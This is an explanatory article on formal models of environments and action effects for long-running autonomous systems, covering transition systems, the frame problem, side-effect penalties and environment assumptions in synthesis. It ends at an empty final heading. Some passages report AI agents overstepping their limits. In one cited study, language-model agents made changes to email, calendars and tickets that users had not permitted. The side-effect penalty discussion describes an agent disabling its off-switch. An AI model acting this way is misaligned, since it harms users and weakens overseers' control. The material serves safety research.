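# Formal models of environments and action effects for safe long-running autonomous systems

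## What a formal model of an environment is

A formal model of an environment is a mathematical description of the situations an autonomous system can be in, the actions it can take in each, and what can happen next. Engineers build such models for warehouse robots, production lines and business software, and they also suit any system that chooses its own actions for long periods without a person approving each one. A program can use the model to work out where an action may lead before the system takes it.

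Most of the theory comes from two fields. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how to find actions that lead to a goal. Formal methods, a branch of computer science, studies how to prove that a program meets its specification. The two fields developed different names for many of the same things, and much recent work combines them.

### States, actions and transitions

The basic formal model of an environment is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that determines which states can follow when an action is taken in a given state. A state describes everything about the world at one moment that matters for the model's purpose. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) starts with the simplest version, in which the rule is a function γ that gives the single state γ(s, a) resulting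 from action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, the system cannot take action a in state s. This version assumes that nothing changes unless the system acts, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that the system always knows the current state. Few real environments, if any, meet all these conditions. A nondeterministic transition system drops the assumption of a single outcome, so γ(s, a) is a set of possible next states.

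The set carries no probabilities. Ghallab and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that designers often lack the statistics to justify the probabilities they would assign, and that in safety-critical work an unlikely outcome, such as a power failure on an aircraft, must be handled just as a likely one must. However, a model without probabilities cannot distinguish a door that sticks once a year from one that sticks every morning, and a system that must be ready for the worst case may have to turn down useful work.

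Designers also leave details out of models on purpose. In a planner's model, "open the door" can be a single action that turns a closed door into an open one. To carry it out, the robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while monitoring the result. The textbook calls a model of what an action does descriptive and a model of how to perform it operational. Planners use descriptive models because searching through thousands of combinations of actions would be far too slow at the level of grips and motor commands.

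### A robot and a door

A delivery robot serves three rooms, A, B and C, which lie in a row. Room A has a charger. A door separates B and C, and the robot cannot control it but can see it from every room. The robot starts in A with a full battery of 6 units. Its task is to visit C and return to A, and it must never be outside A with 0 battery.

| Action | When the robot can take it | Effect on room and battery |
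|---|---|---|
| Move between A and B | Battery at least 1 | Other room, battery down by 1 |
| Move between B and C | Battery at least 1 and door open | Other room, battery down by 1 |
| Wait in B or C | Always | Same room, battery down by 1 until it reaches 0 |
| Wait in A | Always | No change |
| Charge | Only in A | Same room, battery at 6 |

After each action, the environment sets the door to either open or closed. The robot gets through if and only if the door is open when it chooses to move, and the door may then close behind it.

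A state consists of a room, a battery level from 0 to 6 and a door position, which makes 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 states. Four of them break the limit because the robot is in B or C with an empty battery, whether the door is open or closed. Eight others cannot occur if the robot starts in A with a full battery. It cannot be in B with 6 units or in C with 5 or 6, since getting there uses energy, and it cannot be in A with exactly 5, since it comes back from B with at most 4. Modellers usually leave such states in the set. Nau (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* that no plan produces even a nonsensical state, such as a container riding on a robot that carries nothing, if the initial state and the actions are right.

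A computer could store this model as a table that lists two possible next states for each of the 92 pairs of a state and an available action. Such tables quickly become impractically large as models grow. A second door would double the 42 states to 84, and a world that takes thirty yes-or-no facts to describe has more than a billion states. Larger models therefore list the facts that can change, called fluents in planning, and describe each action by the fluents it alters.

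### Who controls what

In the example, the robot chooses the action and the environment determines the door's position. "Environment" means everything outside the system's control, including people, other machines, and a draught in the corridor. Researchers often treat it as the second player in a game to cover every case, without assuming hostile intent.

*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) divides the elementary facts into two separate groups, those the agent controls and those the environment controls. In each round the agent moves first and the environment responds. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) gives the version that suits planning. The agent's actions and the environment's reactions both have preconditions, which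 are the facts that must hold before a move is possible. The state, action and reaction together determine the next state, so the only uncertainty is which reaction will occur. The door example has two reactions, "open" and "closed", and both are always possible. The definition also requires every state to have at least one possible action and one possible reaction, so that play can always continue. This is why a robot with an empty battery can still "wait".

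*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) divides agent from environment differently. The agent controls only its actions, and every fluent belongs to the environment, including the robot's own position and battery level. The designer then assumes that the environment will lower the battery by 1 unit after a move. The whole planning model becomes an assumption that the world behaves as described as long as the agent respects the preconditions. This reading is more useful for safety because it shows what a guarantee depends on. If a worn battery lost 2 units per move, the robot would go from 6 in A to 4 in B, 2 in C and 0 in B. It would break the limit on the way home, even though the reasoning about the model was correct.

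A trace is the sequence of states and actions that one run produces. If the door stays open, the shortest successful trace has four moves, and the robot has 6 units in A, 5 in B, 4 in C, 3 in B and 2 when it returns to A. Those 2 remaining units allow it to wait at most twice outside A during the round trip, since a third wait would leave it in B with 0 units.

A fixed plan of four moves fails if the door is closed when the robot gets to B. The robot needs a strategy, a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far. Formally, an agent strategy is a function from finite sequences of environment moves to agent actions, and an environment strategy is a function from sequences of agent actions to environment moves. An agent strategy and an environment strategy together produce exactly one trace. An agent strategy guarantees a result if it achieves that result against every environment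 strategy the model allows.

Even in a world of 42 states, a strategy may need to use earlier observations as well as the current state. Suppose the robot is in B with 3 units and the door is open. If it has waited there twice on the way out, going on to C can still complete the task, provided the door stays open. If it has come back from C, it should go home. The right action differs even though the state is the same, so the strategy needs some memory of whether the robot has visited C.

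### Limits and tasks

The robot's limit is a safety property, which concerns what a program may do, and its task is a liveness property, which concerns what the program must eventually do. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced this distinction for programs that run concurrently, many of which never stop.

Aminof and colleagues use two definitions based on the prefixes, or finite beginnings, of an endless trace. A trace has a safety property if every prefix passes some test, and a reachability property if at least one prefix does. The robot's limit is a safety property whose test is that, in the latest state, the robot is not outside A with an empty battery. Its task is a reachability property whose test is that the robot is in A and has been in C. Each type is the other's complement, because a trace violates a safety property when at least one prefix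 fails the test.

The difference determines what an observer can learn from watching. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies prefixes of a trace that settle whether a property holds, whatever follows. "The bad state never occurs" is disproved as soon as the bad state occurs, but it can't be proved while the bad state remains possible. "A good state eventually occurs" is proved once a good state occurs and can't be disproved while one remains possible. No finite period of watching can prove or disprove some other requirements, such as a building manager's promise that a door will open again and again forever. The paper also gives a new proof of the classic theorem that every property of endless traces is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A proof assistant has checked all the paper's proofs.

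The robot needs a strategy that meets both requirements. It could stay within the limit by sitting in A forever, but then it would deliver nothing. If it had only the task to complete, it would have no reason to avoid running out of charge in C. Whether any strategy can meet both depends on the door. If the environment may keep the door closed forever, no strategy can guarantee a visit to C.

### Planning, checking and changing

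The most familiar use of a model is planning. A program searches the model for actions that lead to the goal, which is cheaper and safer than trying them out in the building. Ghallab and colleagues describe systems that plan only a few steps ahead, act, observe the result and plan again. This works well in large worlds, but it can lead the system into a state from which it cannot reach the goal. A robot that looked only two steps ahead from A would predict that it would be in C with 4 units of charge left, but it would not foresee that it could run flat behind a closed door four steps later.

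A model can also be used for checks before or during a run. The simplest check during a run compares the world with the next action's preconditions and stops the run if they do not hold. Nau lists problems such a check has to catch: a gripper slipping on the doorknob, a door that turns out to be locked, and a navigation error that takes the robot to the wrong room. A check can also detect failures further ahead. Suppose a robot enters C with 4 units of battery, finds the door closed behind it and waits twice. It now has 2 units, and because the door is still closed, it can only wait again. That leaves 1 unit, and either waiting or moving to B then brings it to 0 outside A. A monitor that reads only the battery gauge reports the failure at 0. A monitor that also has the transition system can report it two actions earlier, when the failure becomes certain. The robot could have prevented the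 failure only by deciding differently before it entered C.

The third use is to change what the system is doing while it runs. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a new goal arrives in the middle of a task. The system must fulfil both the old goal, counted from the start of the run, and the new one, counted from when it arrives. Suppose the robot is in B on its way back from C when an order comes in to charge the battery. It has already made its visit, so it can finish both jobs in two actions, moving to A and charging. A program that ignored the history and restarted the old goal would send the robot to C again. The method also detects when the two goals conflict, but the paper leaves the choice of which to drop to future work. Changes can also be made to the running controller or the system's own program, where a wrong change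 can remove the check that would have caught it.

### The WhiteMech project

The European project WhiteMech (White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms) set out to combine all three uses in one kind of system. Giuseppe De Giacomo, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, led the project under an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council's 2018 call, and its last reporting period ended in April 2025. *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes systems that compute their own behaviour from a mathematical model of the environment and of how their actions affect it. Their tasks have several steps, which may depend on what the system observes along the way, and the system must stay in a safe area throughout.

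De Giacomo argues for this because programs often run in circumstances their designers did not foresee, and having engineers list every adaptation in advance is too expensive and error-prone. WhiteMech instead used reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy from a specification, during operation. When something exceptional happens, the system computes a response with a proof-backed guarantee.

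The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, describes planning as writing a program under assumptions, which are the model of the world. It also explains why the tasks have an end. An agent should reason about its model, compute a course of action, carry it out and be ready for the next task. With an endless task, it would reason once and then execute the same program forever. That suits a human designer who does the reasoning beforehand, but makes little sense for a system that is supposed to reason for itself. The limits, however, continue to apply from one task to the next, since a robot should not run out of battery during any of them.

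The other half of the aim is for the system to be "white-box". WhiteMech's site states that self-programming carries significant risks, so people should be able to analyse and understand the system's behaviour at any moment and keep oversight of it. An explicit model helps because an engineer can read the robot's 42 states and its table of actions and dispute individual lines. This gets harder with a billion states, even when every rule is readable.

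WhiteMech was basic science. It named smart manufacturing, smart spaces and business process management as its driving applications, and its report mentions transferring selected tools to some of them. In the CORDIS article, De Giacomo points to the number of citations to the project's papers as evidence of interest, but citations do not show that any factory depends on the method. The article also describes a next step, in which generative AI would write the mathematical model of a space such as a room and WhiteMech's techniques would then carry out the tasks in it. That would save a great deal of expert labour, but the generated model would need to be checked first, since every guarantee computed afterwards would rest on it.

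## Describing what each action changes and leaves unchanged

The robot's table of actions lists what each action changes, and the reader must assume that everything else stays the same. A program can use this assumption only if someone writes it down, and researchers needed about twenty years to find a way to do so that was both short and correct. The assumption is also where a model most easily goes wrong, because omitting an effect from the table amounts to stating that it doesn't occur.

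### Preconditions and effects in the situation calculus

The situation calculus is a logical language for worlds in which every change results from a named action. John McCarthy proposed it in 1963, and *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) presents the version in use today. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. A situation is a history of actions rather than a state. If the robot goes to B, comes back and charges, it may be in the same state as at the start but in a different situation.

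Fluents take a situation as an argument, so location(s) is the robot's room after the history s, and battery(s) is its charge. Let go(y) be the action of moving to room y. An action precondition axiom gives the exact conditions under which an action is possible:

Poss(go(y), s) ↔ battery(s) ≥ 1 ∧ passable(location(s), y, s)

Here ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". The relation "passable" always holds between A and B, and holds between B and C when the door is open. Effect axioms give an action's results, such as location(do(go(y), s)) = y for moving and battery(do(charge, s)) = 6 for charging.

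### The frame problem

We expect the robot to still be in A after it charges there, but these axioms also allow a history in which it ends up in C. To rule that out, the designer has to add a frame axiom stating that charging does not change the robot's location. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) illustrates the frame problem with a murder. A nephew mixes poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it. One effect axiom states that the mixing makes the tea poisonous, and another that a living person who drinks poison dies. These axioms alone do not imply that the aunt dies, because they do not imply that she is still alive after the nephew mixes the tea. That requires a further axiom stating that people who are alive stay alive when liquids are mixed.

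In the worst case, every pair of an action and a fluent needs two such statements, one for the fluent staying true and one for it staying false. A model with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need 2 × 50 × 200 = 20,000 of them. Most are obvious, such as Brachman and Levesque's (2005) example that electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour. Somebody still has to think of them all, and the program has to reason with them.

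### Reiter's successor state axiom

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published the standard solution in 1991. It starts by collecting the effect axioms fluent by fluent. For a fluent F, let P(a, s) be the condition that action a makes F true in situation s, and let N(a, s) be the condition that it makes F false. All the effect axioms for F then reduce to two, in which → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

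P(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

N(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

The next step is an assumption of completeness: P and N cover every way in which F can change. If F was false and is now true, P must have held. If F was true and is now false, N must have held:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → P(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → N(a, s)

Brachman and Levesque point out that these two formulas are frame axioms in disguise. The last one, rearranged, states that F stays true if it was true and the action did not make it false. As long as P and N never hold together and different action names stand for different actions, all four formulas combine into the successor state axiom, where ∨ means "or":

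F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. The variable a ranges over all actions, so one axiom replaces all the frame axioms for F. The model with 50 actions and 200 fluents now needs 200 successor state axioms and 50 precondition axioms, 250 in all, plus routine statements that the action names are distinct. Each successor state axiom is short if few actions affect its fluent, as is usual in practice.

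The same method works for fluents that have values. The robot's location needs one line, in which ∃z means "for some z":

location(do(a, s)) = y ↔ a = go(y) ∨ (location(s) = y ∧ ¬∃z a = go(z))

The battery has more ways to change. After action a, battery(do(a, s)) = n if and only if one of the following holds:

- a = charge, and n = 6
- a = go(y) for some room y, and n = battery(s) − 1
- a = wait, location(s) ≠ A, and n is the larger of battery(s) − 1 and 0
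- a is neither charging, nor moving, nor waiting outside A, and n = battery(s)

If the robot is in B with 5 units and goes to C, the axioms imply that it is then in C with 4 units. If it charges in A, the location axiom implies that it stays there, because charging is not a move.

The last line of the battery axiom covers waiting in A and any action an engineer adds later. Suppose an engineer fits a headlamp, adds an action that switches it on, and writes an axiom for whether the lamp is lit. The existing battery axiom then implies that the lamp uses no charge. That is correct if the lamp has its own battery, but if it draws on the robot's, this is wrong and nothing in the logic reveals the error.

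### STRIPS, PDDL and action languages

Planners usually have a built-in rule that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, so they don't need to derive what stays the same. STRIPS, a 1971 planner from the Stanford Research Institute, represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For the robot to move from A to B with a full battery, at(A) and battery(6) must be true. STRIPS deletes both facts, adds at(B) and battery(5), and leaves every other fact unchanged. Planning researchers created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. PDDL keeps this rule and adds numbers and effects that depend on conditions. Researchers now also use language models to translate written instructions into PDDL.

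Thielscher distinguishes writing down what an action leaves unchanged from computing it. Successor state axioms remove the need to write this down, but a program that uses them must still infer the value of each fluent it needs at every step of a plan. For 200 fluents and a plan of 30 actions, that can take 6,000 separate inferences. A STRIPS program edits the few entries that an action changes and keeps the rest in memory. However, it needs a complete description of the state because any fact missing from the set counts as false, so it cannot record that the robot does not know whether a parcel is waiting in C.

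Thielscher's fluent calculus removes this restriction. It represents a state, such as at(B) ∘ battery(3) ∘ z, as the known facts joined to a variable z that stands for everything else. An action edits the known part and leaves z unchanged.

STRIPS also cannot express indirect effects. If the robot carries a parcel, the designer has to list the parcel's new location among the effects of every move. Action languages, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz developed in the 1990s, let the designer instead write one general law that a parcel on the robot is in the robot's room. Such a description defines a transition system like the one for the door example, which a planner can search in the usual way.

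### Why the smallest change can be the wrong one

Before Reiter's solution, many researchers hoped that a general principle would make frame axioms unnecessary. Among the histories that fit the effect axioms, a program would keep those in which the fewest things change. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed in the mid-1980s that this can give the wrong answer. In their example, now known as the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a turkey called Fred.

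In the expected history, the gun becomes loaded and stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies. In another history, the gun becomes loaded but unloads for no reason during the wait, and Fred survives. Both histories contain two changes, so a program that relies on minimising change cannot conclude that Fred dies.

A successor state axiom rules out the second history. If unloading is the only action that empties the gun, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded and the action was not unloading. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded. The axiom excludes the second history because no action in it causes the gun to become unloaded, regardless of the total number of changes.

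### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

The ramification problem is how to work out an action's indirect effects. Designers often know these effects only as constraints on states, and a constraint alone does not determine which fluent will change. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives the example of a power plant in which a pump fills a header, the vessel that supplies the boiler. Under one constraint, water enters the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply work. When somebody turns on the pump, three outcomes satisfy this constraint with one further change each: water starts to flow, the power supply breaks down, or the pump breaks down. Only the first makes sense, and minimising change fails here for the same reason as in the gun example.

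McIlraith's remedy is to treat the constraint as a causal rule, in which only the fluent on the right of the arrow can change as a result. An automatic procedure then compiles the constraints and the effect axioms into ordinary successor state axioms. The "sometimes" in the title refers to a limit on this procedure, which works only if no fluent depends on itself through a loop of constraints. For the parcel, the result is:

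parcelRoom(do(a, s)) = y ↔ (carrying(s) ∧ a = go(y)) ∨ (parcelRoom(s) = y ∧ ¬(carrying(s) ∧ ∃z a = go(z)))

Causal direction also matters in the plant because water, once flowing, forms a siphon and keeps flowing until somebody stops the siphon. A designer who wrote "water enters if and only if the pump is on" would wrongly predict that switching off the pump stops the water.

Constraints can also imply preconditions. In the same plant, the pump must not run while somebody fills the header by hand. Switching on the pump does not make the person stop filling the header, so the constraint forbids switching it on until they finish. McIlraith leaves the designer to sort constraints into those that produce effects and those that forbid actions, because both kinds can have the same logical form.

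No designer can list every precondition of an action, which is known as the qualification problem. To move from B to C, the robot needs charge and an open door, but it also needs wheels that turn, a doorway with nobody standing in it and a door that is open wide enough. Soutchanski's tutorial follows the usual practice of ignoring minor conditions and treating the remaining list as complete. A planner may then rely on a move that fails, but the failure is often easy to notice because the model predicts that the robot is in C while its sensors show it in B.

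### Actions with several possible outcomes

Reiter's solution requires every action to have one definite result. A coin flip does not fit, since "heads or tails" does not determine which fluent becomes true. The robot's actions do not fit either, for two reasons. The environment sets the door's state after each action, and the wheels might slip on a wet floor, so that a move uses 1 unit of battery but leaves the robot where it was.

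One way to keep the axioms is to split each move into a part the robot chooses and a part the environment chooses. The action go(y) becomes go(y, grip) or go(y, slip). The location changes only with "grip", the battery falls by 1 with either, and each complete action again has a single result. The door's two reactions can be modeled the same way. A slip outside A uses as much battery as a wait there, so the 2 spare units of the robot's round trip are enough for two slips or waits in total.

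Designers who have reliable figures can instead give each outcome a probability. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a function T assigns a probability to every possible next state for each state and action. Either way, the designer must list the outcomes. If nobody considered that the robot might slide into the wall, that event will be missing from the model.

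### Effects nobody listed

Suppose the robot scrapes the paint off the doorframe each time it passes. None of the model's 42 states includes paint, so a scraped doorframe and an intact one are the same in the model. A planner will choose the route, a proof will confirm that it meets the specification, and a monitor that uses the model will allow it. Only something outside the model, such as a person in the corridor, can detect the damage.

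Researchers can measure such effects in office software because it records every change. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 study of language-model agents, reverses the usual default by explicitly listing the changes each task permits and counting any other change as damage. The study tested 11 models of the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models caused damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a typical case, an agent answers a customer's email as asked but also comments on a linked internal ticket.

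Much of the total comes from ambiguous requests. For example, when two emails fit the user's description of the one to forward, the agent should ask which one the user means, so the set of permitted changes is empty. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal still caused damage. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, although their success rates were similar.

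A list of permitted changes is practical when all changes pass through a few programs. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, go further and give each software tool a declaration of what it reads, writes or destroys, but physical objects such as doorframes come with no such declaration.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a remedy that requires no list of bad effects. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner and cannot get it out again, every goal that involves moving the crate becomes harder, so the penalty discourages the push.

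The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward R(s, a). The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals and may be random. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then did its best for goal i. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The reward the agent actually maximises is:

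R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 on three auxiliary goals, and that after pushing the crate it could score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The push changes the scores by 0.4, which is 0.2 of the 2.0 total the agent could score after doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.134. If the reward for the task is 1, the agent will still push the crate when there is no other way to complete the task, but it will prefer a detour if the delay reduces its reward by less than 0.134.

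The formula counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. It also compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing it with the starting state would penalise the agent for changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and give it a reason to stop them. If the comparison were with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent that had earned its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt would have a reason to put the vase back and let it break.

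Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards. They compared AUP with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
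| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effect with the crate. But the version of AUP that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test because most of the effect of disabling the switch appears only some steps later. AUP spares designers from deciding which effects are bad. However, the effects must still show up in the states or observations the agent uses to compute its values, so a robot with no information about paint would still scrape the doorframe.

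*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem, since no designer can list and penalise every bad effect. They applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for making or removing certain cells and was not told to leave green cells alone. AUP needed only one auxiliary reward, which the agent obtained by exploring at random and compressing its observations into one number.

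In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. In a more crowded building task, it caused 63% and earned less reward. In a task that involved removing cells, it caused about three-quarters. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where the world was otherwise still, but it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. With λ set too high, the AUP agent stopped moving.

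Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP has no rule for choosing λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseers and raise λ after each observed harm, which helps only with harm that somebody observes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than other people's. A robot that parks across a lift door may lose hardly any of its options while trapping a person inside.

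## Describing what the environment may do in return

The successor state axioms specify how a move changes the robot's room and battery, but not how the door behaves. If the door may stay closed forever, no strategy can guarantee the delivery. The designer must therefore decide which environment behaviors the model allows, and every later guarantee depends on that decision.

### Opponent, fair, random or limited by rules

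| How the designer treats the environment | What this means for the door | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an opponent | Open or closed at every step, perhaps closed forever | A guarantee covers every listed outcome | Often no strategy exists |
| As fair | Closed for any length of time, but not forever | Suits tasks the system can retry | Sets no deadline |
| As random | Closed with a given probability | Shows how large a risk is | Needs reliable figures |
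| As limited by stated rules | Closed for at most k steps in a row | Allows firm guarantees with a deadline | Guarantees lapse if the door breaks the rule |

*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) shows that modeling the environment as an opponent can be too strong an assumption. In its example, a robot and a person share a workspace with three charging stations. The robot must keep out of the person's way, and to recharge it must stay at a station for two consecutive steps. Since the person can always step into the robot's lane, a synthesis tool correctly reports that no controller exists. An engineer would still write a controller by hand, and it would work as long as the person occasionally went elsewhere.

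Fairness would help that robot, which can back off and try again any number of times. It helps the delivery robot much less, because fairness allows any finite run of bad outcomes. A fair door can close as the robot enters C with 4 units and stay closed until the battery is empty.

Raju and colleagues limit the environment's memory instead. A person whose behaviour fits a machine with three memory states can block at most two of the three stations, so the robot can watch, learn which one is free and use it. With four states, the person can block all three. Deciding whether some strategy succeeds against every environment with a given number of states is PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. The problem becomes easier, though still not easy, if the robot can never trap itself by experimenting. The delivery robot could trap itself by entering C to find out how long the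 door stays closed.

A designer can also give up the guarantee of success. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes best-effort synthesis as a way for agents to exploit a cooperative environment when they cannot force success.

### Assumptions as sets of strategies

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, by Aminof, De Giacomo, Murano and Rubin, gives one definition that covers opponents, fair environments and rule-bound environments. An environment assumption is a non-empty set Ω of environment strategies. An agent strategy achieves a goal under Ω if it guarantees that goal against every strategy in Ω. If Ω were empty, there would be no trace to test, so every strategy would count as achieving every goal, and even a robot that never left A would count as having delivered its parcel.

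Designers usually write assumptions in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which the agent and the environment produce together. Used as an assumption, the formula represents the set of environment strategies that make it true whatever the agent does. If no such strategy exists, the formula is not an assumption. For example, "the robot eventually charges" (F charge) is not an assumption, because the robot can refuse to charge. "The door is open again and again" (GF open) is one, because the environment controls the door.

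The environment may be able to enforce each of two formulas but not both together. For example, it can enforce "if the robot waits, the door is open at the next step" by always opening the door, and "whenever the robot is in B, the door is closed" by always closing it. But if the robot goes to B and waits there, the two formulas together require the door to be both open and closed at the next step.

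A designer can check a formula by solving a synthesis problem with the roles reversed, which means looking for an environment strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the agent does. *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) proves that this check is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Planning domains always pass, with or without fairness, so only extra rules need the check.

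To turn a planning domain into a formula, the designer writes down the initial state and one rule for each action. If the action occurs while its precondition holds, then one of its possible effects holds at the next step and every other fluent keeps its value. For the robot's move from B to C with 5 units, this gives:

G((room = B ∧ battery = 5 ∧ open ∧ go(C)) → X(room = C ∧ battery = 4))

The door is missing from the right-hand side because the environment may set it to open or closed. The formula also doesn't specify what happens if the robot drives at a closed door, so the designer adds to the robot's goal the requirement that it act only when the preconditions hold.

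*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) applies the same interpretation to office software, treating the specification of a business process as the set of environment strategies that enforce it.

### Three specifications for the door

The domain formula leaves the door free, and the designer can add one of three specifications to it:

- **Unrestricted:** true
- **Closed for at most one step in a row:** G(¬open → X open)
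- **Closed for at most k steps in a row:** G(open ∨ X open ∨ XX open ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ open)

Xᵏ means "k steps later", so the last formula requires the door to be open in at least one of any k + 1 consecutive positions. If the door is closed at the start, that position counts as one of the k consecutive closed positions allowed. The sequence open, closed, closed, open is acceptable for k = 2 but not for k = 1. All three formulas are legitimate assumptions because the environment can satisfy them by leaving the door open.

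To use the bound in a transition system, the designer has to record how long the door has been closed. The door then has k + 1 possible values: open, closed for one step, and so on up to closed for k steps. Once the door has been closed for k steps, the only possible reaction is "open". The robot's model has 3 × 7 × (k + 1) states, which is still 42 for k = 1 but 63 for k = 2 and 231 for k = 10.

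Every environment strategy that respects k = 1 also respects k = 2, so a robot strategy that works for k = 2 also works for k = 1. A smaller k makes more tasks possible, but the real door is more likely to violate that bound.

The assumption that the door is fair, GF open, is weaker than any of these bounds. The door may stay closed for 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, as long as it always opens again. As with the building manager's promise, no finite observation can disprove this assumption, whereas a bound of k is disproved once the door has stayed closed for k + 1 steps in a row.

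Rules of this kind can also apply to numbers. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with the assumption that a value chosen by the environment never falls below zero and rises by at most 2 per step.

Software can also work out what a system needs from its environment. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) presents an algorithm that derives an assumption about the environment from the system's goal. The assumption is strong enough for the system to succeed, the environment can meet it whatever the system does, and it rules out no way in which the two could cooperate. For the robot, the assumption would describe the door it needs, but somebody would still have to check whether the building has such a door.

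### Fairness and randomness

Planning researchers use "fair" in two senses. In the logical sense, if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome must follow infinitely often. For a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, the formula is GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X s′). In the stochastic sense, outcomes are random, and each possible outcome has a probability above zero that need not be known.

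*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that the difference between these two kinds of fairness doesn't matter if the goal is only to reach some state. A finite-memory strategy reaches that state on every logically fair trace if and only if it does so with probability 1 in a random environment.

The two senses of fairness are not equivalent for goals about the order of events. In the paper's counterexample, an agent has one action and moves among three places in a row: left, middle and right. From either end it goes to the middle, and from the middle the environment sends it left or right. The goal is to be at the left and then at the left again two steps later. A random environment eventually produces this with probability 1, but a logically fair environment can alternate between left and right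 forever, using both outcomes infinitely often without ever meeting the goal.

The door can do the same while the robot waits in A with a full battery. If the door repeats the pattern open, open, closed, closed, every possible transition, including staying open or staying closed, keeps occurring, yet the door is never open three times in a row.

Specialists have missed this distinction. The paper identifies three published algorithms that were presented for logical fairness but are correct only for random environments. The algorithms combine the planning domain with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal. A trace that is fair in the original domain need not be fair in the combined one, so the algorithms can overlook a trace that defeats the strategy.

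### Succeeding by breaking an assumption

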